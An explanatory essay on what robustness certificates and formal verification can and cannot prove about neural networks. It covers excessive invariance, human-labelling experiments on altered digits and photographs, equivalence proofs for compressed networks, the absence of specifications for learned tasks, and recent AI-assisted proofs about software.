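Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give a minimal model of the problem. Each example has two features, with values 0 or 1, that always agree in the data. The true answer depends on only one of them, and no number of examples can show which. If the features are "disease" and "drain", and the true answer depends on "disease", a network could still answer "ill" whenever "drain" is above 0.5. Every example in the data then gets the right answer, with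 a certificate that changes of up to ε = 0.2 in each feature won't alter it. A patient with the disease but no drain gets the wrong answer, "healthy", also with a certificate.

Using a single scanner or hospital does not necessarily remove shortcuts. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* studies scanners that make images from the sound tissue gives off when laser light hits it. It mainly compares two devices, but it warns that a single device can cause the same problem because its sensors change with age. If a clinic scans patients first and healthy volunteers later, the sensors' age will correlate with the diagnosis.

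Training a network to be stable can increase or decrease its reliance on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed examples, in a simple linear model. It increased reliance on the shortcut when they measured perturbations by the sum of the changes or by straight-line distance. When they used the largest single change, reliance increased only if the shortcut feature had a larger scale than the genuine feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) adds that, with the largest-change measure, adversarial training can reduce reliance on a shortcut that matches the right answer only moderately often. It can also do so for a very strong shortcut if the genuine feature is easy to learn. A certificate of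 stability does not show which effect training had on a particular network.

### What certified accuracy adds

Researchers can answer part of this argument, because they seldom report certificates alone. They usually report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the network labels it correctly and has a certificate for it. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that always gives the same answer has a certificate for every image but a certified accuracy of only 10%.

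Certified accuracy establishes one of the missing premises, that the network is right at the reference input, to the extent that the test labels are right. It does not establish that the true answer is the same throughout the ball around that input. The stability specification in Yang and Rinard's lecture slides *Verification of Deep Learning Models* requires the network to give every x′ in the ball the true label of the centre x, whereas correctness requires the true label of x′ itself.

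Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the network's answer with:

| f(x′) must equal | Name of the definition | Premises still missing on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| f(x), the network's answer at the centre | prediction change | right at the centre, constant truth |
| O(x), the true answer at the centre | corrupted instance | constant truth |
| O(x′), the true answer at x′ itself | error region | none |

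A certificate alone shows that the network's prediction stays the same under the allowed perturbations, which meets the prediction-change definition of robustness. Certified accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, which requires the prediction to match the original input's true label. Neither uses the error-region definition, which compares the prediction with the true label of the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives the practical reason, which is that researchers usually have no labels for perturbed inputs.

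Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer the error-region definition, because under the other definitions a classifier that is always correct can count as unstable. For example, if the task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, changing any digit changes the right answer, so a program that always answers correctly is unstable at every input. Gourdeau and colleagues also proved that ordinary training examples cannot generally make up for the missing labels. If an attacker can change one digit, and nothing is known about how the examples are distributed, no reasonable number of random labelled examples is enough to learn even very simple families of rules well enough to be right throughout the ball. Assumptions about the distribution can help, and so can the ability to ask for the true answer at any chosen input.

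The premise that the true label stays the same throughout the ball is very plausible for photographs and a small ε. Changing each colour value by two steps out of 255 is very unlikely to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a ship. The premise can fail for larger balls and other distance measures, as an experiment with human labellers in the next section shows.

Using small balls still leaves a problem of coverage, because a new photograph will almost never fall inside the ball around a labelled test image. Running the verifier on the new photograph gives it its own ball, but nobody has the label for the centre, since finding that label was the reason for using the network. Cullen and colleagues similarly point out that many academic papers rely on knowing the true class, which the people who deploy a network do not know.

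Someone using the network on a new photograph would want to know how likely its label is to be right once the verifier has proved the label stable. Certified accuracy does not measure this probability. It depends partly on how often the network is stable and wrong, but researchers usually evaluate certificates only on correctly classified examples, as *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) observes.

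The published figures give a range for the share of stable answers that are right. At ε = 2/255, Ladner and colleagues' standard-width network was both right and certified on 66.04% of the test images, and it mislabelled 16.46%. If none of the mislabelled images was stable, all the certified answers were right. If all of them were stable, the share of stable answers known to be right was 66.04 / (66.04 + 16.46), or 80%. At ε = 8/255, the minimum is 45%. The real figures are probably well above these minimums, because networks tend to be less stable where they are wrong. But certified accuracy is not enough to calculate them, and they would apply only to photographs that resemble the test images.

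The test labels come from people. If they contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, certified accuracy counts a stable mistake as a success.

### Proofs that two networks agree

Some verifiers compare two networks instead of comparing one network's answers at different inputs. Developers often compress a network so that it runs on a small device. They can prune it (remove weights or whole units) or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely). They then want a proof that the compressed network behaves like the original.

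Teuber, Kern and colleagues note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that agreement between two networks, like stability, is comparatively easy to specify. The requirement can be that the networks' outputs differ by less than a set amount, or that both networks give the same label. Close outputs don't guarantee matching labels. If one network scores two labels 0.50 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.50, each score differs by only 0.01, but the networks choose different labels.

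The tool VeryDiff calculates bounds on the difference between two networks at every layer. This works well when the networks have similar weights, because much of the uncertainty cancels out. On a set of pruned networks for handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved that the outputs were close in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN.

If a compressed network gives the same label as the original everywhere in a region, it is right exactly where the original is right in that region. Proving this is valuable if somebody has already shown that the original is correct. Otherwise, the proof also guarantees that the compressed network repeats any mistakes the original makes there. If retraining after pruning happened to correct one of those mistakes, the verifier would report the correction as a violation.

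Equivalence proofs can cover larger regions than small balls around individual inputs. Pruning nearly always changes some answers, so Teuber and colleagues require the pruned and original networks' labels to match only where the original's confidence is at least δ. They tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the need for very fast answers makes pruning attractive. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. For some networks, the proof held only for δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which they call an extremely limited guarantee. They also explicitly assume that the original network is trustworthy. If it is wrong with confidence of at least δ, the proof guarantees that the pruned network gives the same wrong answer.

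*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. A strict test rejects a compressed network whether it deviates from the original on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. *SimCert* instead requires a guarantee that the two networks' outputs are close on at least a share γ of the input region. It measures that share by volume, but the inputs that occur in practice may fill only a tiny part of the region. A compressed network could therefore match the original on 99% of the volume and still differ from it on every input it receives.

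## Has a network been proved stable and found to be wrong?

Yes, in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues took a network with stability certificates for 87% of its test images, altered some of the handwritten digits without exceeding the certified distance, and asked people what they read. On the digits altered by hand, the network's answer matched the people's in only 12% of cases. The certificates were valid, but the assumption that the true answer stays the same everywhere within the certified distance was false.

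This error, in which the network keeps its answer although the true answer has changed, is called excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term and contrasted it with the better-known error of excessive sensitivity, in which the network changes its answer although the true answer has not changed. The 2018 definition set no limit on how much an image could be altered. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the search is trivial without it. Starting from an 8, any other digit that the network mislabels as an 8 would count. They also counted an altered image only if people read it as a different digit, which ruled out meaningless smudges.

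### How they altered the digits

They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks could withstand large changes, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

The automatic method starts from a test image, say an 8. A program rotates, shifts, slants and resizes training images of other digits until it finds one that is very close to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then changes the 8 to look more like the 3. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the program blends the two images as far as ε allows. If the limit applies to the number of changed pixels, it groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries changing various combinations of clusters, and keeps a combination that looks like a plausible digit. The successful examples made with this second approach changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The program never uses the network under test, so the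 same images can be used for every network.

The team generated 100 examples automatically for each distance measure, and one member altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the image the same label and that label differed from the original.

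| Alteration | People read a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Careless labelling cannot explain these figures, since all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. But some of the automatic figures may be slightly too high. An earlier workshop version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, has the same 55% and 21% in its table, but according to its text, only 48 and 14 images reached the 70% threshold. The higher figures probably include images for which a new digit was the most common answer without reaching the threshold.

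### The certified network's answers

Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained the certified network in 2019. Its certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 was at least 87%.

On the 100 automatic examples at that distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from the proof. It agreed with the human evaluators on 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%), because people changed their reading of 37 images and the network hardly ever changed its answer. On the 50 handmade examples, people changed their reading of 88%, and the network agreed with them on the remaining 12%, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve.

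Some of the errors must come from digits that have a certificate. Among 50 random test digits, six or seven should lack one, and the network disagreed with people on 44. Even if every uncertified digit was among those 44, about 37 of the errors lay inside certified balls.

A network that always agreed with people would have had a much lower certified accuracy. It could be certified only where the digit stays the same throughout the ball, and the handmade examples suggest that this is true of at most about 12% of test digits at ε = 0.4. A certified accuracy of 87% at that distance is therefore evidence that the network is wrong somewhere in most of the certified balls.

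Such a network is possible partly because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. At ε = 0.4, a pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.4 and a pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.6. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would erase all these changes, so it would be extremely stable. The workshop version shows pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding.

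### Why changing the distance does not solve the problem

An ε smaller than 0.4 removes errors of excessive invariance, but it can leave the network too sensitive to harmless changes just outside the ball.

The workshop version illustrates this with a photograph of a tennis ball. Adding nearly invisible noise moves the image by 24.3, measured as straight-line distance. Editing out the ball, so that a strawberry becomes the main object, moves it by only 23.2. If the network is stable up to 24.3, it must give the edited picture the same label as the original. If it is stable only up to 23, a little noise may still change its answer. No value of ε covers the noise and leaves out the edit. (The example is not perfectly clean, since the original photograph contains both objects.)

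The problem arises whenever some harmless change to the input is larger than one that alters the true answer. A better distance measure would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

One network can also have both faults in different places. In an artificial task from the workshop version, every input is a list of 500 numbers that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the network has to identify the sphere. The network ignores ten of the numbers but is almost 100% accurate on test data. Changing only the ignored numbers can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the network still answers "inner". If a point starts on the outer sphere, shrinking the other 490 numbers and enlarging the ignored ten can keep it on that sphere but change the answer to "inner". A test for excessive sensitivity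 that started only from inner points would find nothing wrong.

### Robust networks and an ordinary one

Tramèr and colleagues also tested five networks that other researchers had designed to resist attacks, and an undefended network, which had no special training for stability. They used only the automatic examples that had changed people's reading. The table gives the share of these examples on which each network agreed with people.

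| Alteration | Undefended network | Five robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| ε = 0.4 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

The undefended network did best in every row. But the second row covers only 21 images, so 33% is seven images, and in the workshop version the undefended network got none of the ε = 0.3 examples right. Some alterations were also larger than the distance a particular network was designed for.

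A second experiment gives better evidence that training for stability causes the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks against attacks of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the attacks in training, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even training against attacks smaller than 0.1 reduced agreement.

This training helps only up to about the chosen distance, but it also does harm beyond that distance. A network trained at 0.3 kept the original label under 92% of attacks of that size, but only 7% of attacks at 0.4. Yet a network trained at 0.2 was worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

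Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can be this wrong and still do well on the test set because MNIST contains features that predict its labels but not what people would read in images generally. For example, the number of pixels brighter than ½ is probably little help in telling whether an arbitrary image shows an 8. It is a fairly good clue in MNIST, where all the digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and changing the pixels by 0.4 hardly affects the count.

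They make the idea precise with an artificial task. The first feature, x₁, is either ½ or −½, and its sign is the true answer. The second, x₂, is either 1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the answer, but in the tidied-up dataset its sign nearly always matches. A rule based on x₁ cannot be stable at ε = 0.99, because a change of slightly more than ½ reverses the sign of x₁. A rule based on x₂ can, and it also gets nearly every example in the dataset right. But an attacker can always reverse the true answer within that distance without changing the rule's answer. The stability requirement therefore excludes the right rule, because it demands more stability than the true answer has, and favours a shortcut much like the chest drain in the X-rays.

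### Attempts at a remedy

If shortcuts are the cause, more varied training images should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training before adding the worst-case noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Another approach is to train on the altered digits, which requires the right label for each one. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found that the automatic method's labels were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network with those labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, so they asked ten people to label 500 examples. This does not undermine the 2020 results, which used labels supplied by people, but it makes this training harder to automate.

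Rauter and colleagues then compared several ways of training, using attacks of up to 0.3 and the handmade digits from 2020:

| Training | Normal digits | Attacked digits, original label | Handmade digits, people's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against attacks, then on altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

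Training on both at once recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people but lowered resistance to attacks by about ten points. That was a better compromise than training on one after the other, though agreement was still lower than the ordinary network's. The experiment used one small network and one collection of digits, with no certificates, and the scores fluctuated considerably during training.

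*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At ε = 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still requires the answer "frog". With one common method, doubling the training distance from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81% to 65%. The paper's alternative requires the original label only for altered images that still resemble the original. For the strongest alterations, it lets the answer move part of the way towards another class.

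The method improved the network's resistance to attacks at both distances. But people can't label every altered image during training, so Addepalli and colleagues used the network's own predictions in place of human judgement. They also assumed that changes of up to 8/255 never change what people see in an image.

### The distances in use now

Researchers still use 8/255. For certified training, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a collection of somewhat larger photographs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses the same distances on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. All of these distances are smaller than the 0.4 used in the 2020 experiment.

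The old problem remains for MNIST at 0.3, where handmade changes altered people's reading of 26% of the digits. A network that agreed with people everywhere could therefore have a certified accuracy of at most about 74%. Kaulen and colleagues found that several well-tuned methods reach nearly the same results on this benchmark, and think performance on it has probably hit a barrier. Further gains there would be doubtful evidence of progress anyway. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates a related limit from the uncertainty of labels near the boundaries between classes. The limit was 85.72% in one experiment, and a network with certified training had already reached 84.24%.

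The assumption that the true answer stays the same appears to be false for some CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network on all 10,000 test images. It was wrong on 2,629, including those it had already got wrong before the attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions and judged that 727 no longer fitted the original label. For 39% of those, or about 280 images, most of the people chose the same new label as the network.

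The usual benchmark counts those 280 or so answers as failures, although the network had responded to a change that people also saw. If another network were certified to give the original label throughout one of those balls, it would be wrong by these people's judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test certified networks, so the experiment does not show how often this happens. The panel was also tiny and hardly independent. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports anecdotally that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, mostly read a house altered within 8/255 as a road, and an altered sea as a mountain. Neither test covered 2/255 or 1/255, where such changes are much less likely.

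Larger changes to larger photographs strongly affect people's answers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used a network trained for stability to find changes to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. At a straight-line distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. This distance equals about 20/255 per colour value if spread evenly over the image, and is ten times the distance used to train the network. The result is therefore a reason to avoid much larger balls, but it is not evidence that the balls in use are wrong.

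### Photographs outside the ball

More recent experiments mainly use images far from any certified ball. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a way to change a photograph step by step towards a different one while the network's confidence in the original label stays almost constant. Networks trained for stability gave the same answer well beyond the distance used in training, as the digit networks had.

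Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered images until they looked like coloured noise, yet the network under attack kept the original label with nearly full confidence. A second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training did not help. But the human test had only five participants, and most of these images had become unrecognisable rather than turning into a different object. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately left unrecognisable images out of their definition.

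Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Using four ImageNet networks trained for stability at 4/255 and an image generator, they made 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's label matched a person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

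The average of one half was unavoidable, because whenever a person picks one of two labels, exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches. The four networks could still have differed from one another, but none did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people on 61% to 73% of the choices, still well below the agreement among people, and the more robust ones did no better. Reznik and colleagues point out that training for stability constrains a network only near the training photographs, and these pictures were not near them.

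However, training a network for stability can bring what it ignores in photographs closer to what people ignore, even though the match remains incomplete. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), researchers changed photographs as much as possible while keeping a network's response the same, then asked people to identify the results. People recognised the images made with a robust network significantly more often than those made with a standard one.

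## Why is there usually no specification?

In the experiments on digits and photographs, people supplied the true answers one image at a time. A verifier would need a rule it can use to calculate the true answers for infinitely many images. For most learned tasks, nobody has written such a rule, and for some, it is doubtful that anyone could.

### Tasks that nobody can define

Turing proved that his factorial program faithfully computes a mathematical function. Albarghouthi calls this property functional correctness and considers it an unrealistic goal for deep learning. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in a picture or to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks for these tasks instead of programming them.

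The specification is usually missing partly because of a selection effect. If a task has a clean definition, a programmer can often turn it into a program without training a network, so the tasks left for learning mostly have no clean definition. But engineers sometimes train a network to replace a program or a table that is correct but too slow or too large.

A specification for recognizing cats is hard to write because it must define "cat" in terms of pixel values, the only input the network receives. Including "has whiskers" doesn't help unless someone also defines whiskers in pixels. The specification must accept a black cat at night and a cat's tail sticking out from under a sofa, but reject a fox. Whether a lion or a cartoon cat counts depends on what the labels are for, so someone would have to decide that before writing the specification.

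Ordinary software often lacks a specification too. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay published by Galois in June 2025, Mike Dodds argues that formally verifying GCC, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), would be very expensive, but people know how to do it because a verified compiler already exists. For a web browser, nobody would know what to prove. Dodds suspects that no precise and coherent specification can be written for browsers, word processors or even the PDF format. The exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which are the small cores of some operating systems.

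Dodds lists what useful specifications tend to have in common. They are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, the system's designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. They also describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. An image classifier has a clear boundary, where pixels go in and a label comes out. But a full rule for "cat" in terms of pixels would be neither simple nor easy to reason about, and people would disagree about parts of it.

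A browser is still easier to specify than a neural network because programmers wrote each part of it for some purpose. They can often specify one part, such as the code that unpacks compressed files, without specifying the rest. The layers of a trained network have no stated purposes. Training data do not provide a specification either, and Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that people must specify properties for learned programs just as they must for handwritten ones.

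### Would a specification of "cat" already be a classifier?

A complete specification for labelling photographs, in a form that a computer can run, would be a program that takes a photograph and a label and outputs whether the label is right, with an answer that always matches the oracle's. If there were ten possible labels, anyone could classify a photograph by running the program once for each label and keeping the one it accepts, so the specification would need only a few more lines of code to become a perfect classifier.

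Proving that a classifier is correct looks circular, because it first requires a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one would have little use for the network, except perhaps as a faster copy.

Training a second network as the specification does not help, because somebody would then have to prove that the second network is correct. People can serve as the oracle without such a proof, since their judgement defines the right answer here, but a verifier cannot calculate with that judgement.

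The argument applies only to complete specifications. Without solving the task, people can still write a condition that rules out only some wrong answers, because such a condition is not a classifier.

### A distance that matches human judgement

A stability proof needs a distance for which nearby images have the same true answer. Pixel distances are unreliable here, as the photograph of the tennis ball showed. A perfect distance would bring back the problem of defining "cat", even though it may seem to require much less, as the proof by Tramèr and colleagues shows.

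They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same true label as x are closer to x than any image with a different true label. In symbols,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

To prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, they turn each one into the other.

An aligned distance for handwritten digits, together with one correctly labelled image of each digit, is enough to classify any new digit image correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier measures the new image's distance to each of the ten stored images and copies the label of the closest. If the new image is really a 7, only the stored 7 has the same true label. By the definition of alignment, the stored 7 is then closer than the other nine, so the classifier outputs 7. The same reasoning works for every digit.

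Nearest-neighbour classifiers usually make mistakes even with a great many examples. This one classifies every digit correctly with only ten, because whoever built the distance already put into it everything needed to tell digits apart.

Conversely, given a perfect classifier f, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. Every 7 is then at distance 0 from every other 7 and at distance 1 from everything else, so the distance is aligned.

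The lemma has limited scope because perfect alignment is a very strong condition. It requires, for example, that a small, crossed 7 in the corner of an image be closer to a large, plain 7 in the middle than any 1 is. A certificate requires only that all images inside one ball have the same true label as the reference input. Ordinary pixel distance probably meets this weaker condition for nearly all photographs at ε = 2/255.

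But a ball that contains only the reference input achieves it too, and certifying that ball proves no more than running the network once. Shrinking the ball makes the assumption about the true answer safer but the certificate less informative. A better distance could improve this tradeoff without being perfect, and the lemma allows that. It rules out finding a perfect distance first and using it to avoid defining the task.

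### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

The circularity argument is weak when there are many possible answers, because it turns a program that checks answers into one that finds them by trying every possible answer, and that would take too long.

Checking a factorization is easier than finding one. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the factor 83 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on takes 82 divisions. For a number with many hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, but no published method can reliably find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Sorting is similar, although the difference is smaller. Its two-line specification is complete but contains no method for sorting, and twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to test each one against the specification.

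So a specification need not solve the task, but this helps very little with classification. Any specification that lets a computer check labels quickly also lets it classify fairly quickly, because it can check each possible label until it finds the right one. With k labels, this takes at most k times as much work as checking one. For digits k is 10, and for the usual version of ImageNet it is 1,000.

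The reply works best for tasks with an enormous number of possible answers. Even then, somebody must be able to state exactly what makes an answer right. Learned tasks differ a good deal in this respect:

| Task | Exact statement of a right answer? | How to check one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | yes | run a proof checker |
| Drawing up a timetable without clashes | yes | look for clashes |
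| Choosing the best move in chess | yes, from the rules | usually far too much computation |
| Forecasting tomorrow's temperature | yes, the thermometer's reading | wait until tomorrow |
| Translating English into Hindi | no | ask a bilingual reader |
| Recognising a cat | no | ask someone to look |

A task can have many possible answers and still lack a specification. A sentence has countless possible translations, and a bilingual reader can probably judge one faster than write one, but the check depends on a person because nobody has a formula for "means the same". A weather forecast has a definite right answer, but nobody knows it when the network has to answer. People can score past forecasts, but they can't prove the next one right.

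Specification has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI company's language model, Claude, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of it. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody had to analyse Claude's weights or specify how it should reason, because a proof checker checks every proof in the same way, whoever wrote it.

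A proof checker checks one answer after the network has produced it, which guarantees nothing about the next answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a rejected proof does no damage and the model can try again. But a network that looks for pedestrians from a moving car has no checker to reject its answer when it misses someone, and there may be no time for a second attempt. To rule out such mistakes in advance, a verifier would have to prove that the network is correct on every input, which requires a specification that nobody has.

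### The rest of the machine

A network is often one part of a larger system. To prove something about that system, engineers have to give the verifier a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that should hold. A learned component can make each of these hard to supply, for different reasons.

In a car that brakes by itself when its camera shows an obstacle, the neural network is so large and has so many inputs that the system is hard to analyse. Engineers may not know how many other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to include in a model of the environment, let alone how they will behave. The network's task, reporting an obstacle whenever there is one, may be impossible to specify formally. A faster verifier would help with the size of the network, but engineers would still need a description of the road and a definition of an obstacle.

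A property can be easier to write for the whole car than for its network. "The car never comes within a metre of another object" is about positions and speeds, which physics can describe, rather than pixels. But a proof still has to connect the objects on the road to the network's output. Engineers can assume that the network is right often enough, which leaves its correctness unproven, or they can model how a scene produces an image.

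### What stronger proof tools can do

Even a perfect verifier could not establish whether the label at the centre of a stable ball was right. Proof tools have become much stronger, though the most striking progress has been with ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude formally proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, and the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years. The new project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

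The specifications came from existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Each specification requires the program to handle every input under 64 megabytes without failing, while a fuzz test checks only the inputs it runs.

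Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions was roughly 600,000 lines long, or 33 per instruction. Rocq, an established proof checker, checked the results, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library.

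Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of an assertion (a check that developers write into the code). According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every way of using the libraries. It also reports that the proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and that they do not show the libraries are free of other bugs. Claude could not prove some programs correct even with a specification, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications too.

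Further work could lift some of these limits. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Two companies produced it using AI models and expert guidance. Like the RISC-V proofs, it is about the machine code itself, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

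Even with better models of processors, proving that a program does not crash would not prove that it does its job. The team could produce the specifications automatically because "does not crash" applies to every program, whatever its purpose, just as stability applies to every classifier. A library for unpacking files could return an empty file every time and still meet the specification, as long as it never crashed and no assertion caught the error. Similarly, a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, even when that answer is wrong.

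Programmers use the term "logic bugs" for errors that such properties don't cover. An online shop that accepts the same voucher twice has a logic bug, even if its software never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Such methods help find errors, but nobody can prove that no logic bugs remain while the rules are still implicit.

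When people have written down the rules, the new tools can prove much more. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for that format. This is far closer to functional correctness than a proof that the code never crashes. It was possible because engineers had agreed on the standard in 1996, but no comparable standard defines which images show a cat.

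These results fit a hypothesis that Dodds proposed more than a year earlier in the essay for Galois. Dodds wrote that once a system has a good specification, verifying it is "not difficult, merely expensive". AI has now made it much cheaper. The programs with specifications but no proofs suggest that some difficulty remains, but for software of this kind the hypothesis looks much stronger than it did in 2025. It doesn't apply to photographs, because there is no good specification for them.

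### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

People who verify software for a living have drawn a similar conclusion. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had a Claude model translate a piece of the company's software into a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run like this does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the bottleneck moves to specifying, modelling and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer sells that kind of work, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but other people's experience supports it.

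Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it uncovered a real bug. Claude took no shortcuts that the team could detect. Most of the human labour went into the definitions and theorem statements, which a proof checker has to take as given. Some of these contained mistakes, and at least one mistake made a theorem weaker than the paper's claim. The checker could not detect this because the weaker theorem was also true, though Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team found most such problems only after building a tool to help people read the statements.

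No proof can close this last gap, because what somebody meant is not a formal object that a computer could compare with the formal statement. The gap is tiny for Fermat's Last Theorem, since anyone who reads the notation can compare one line with another, but it can be wide for a large program. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification and agrees that AI has brought it into the mainstream within a year. But Keles also remarks that verified systems can still have bugs, and that the word "verified" does not inspire much confidence in a system.

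A language model could write the specifications as well. For software this is often reasonable, because the model can draw on documentation, standards and tests, and people can read the result. Drawing on the code itself is dangerous. Dodds notes that with old systems, whatever the program does now may count as the specification, so any change violates it. A specification like that includes the program's existing mistakes, just as a stability proof uses whatever label the network gives at the reference input, even if that label is wrong.

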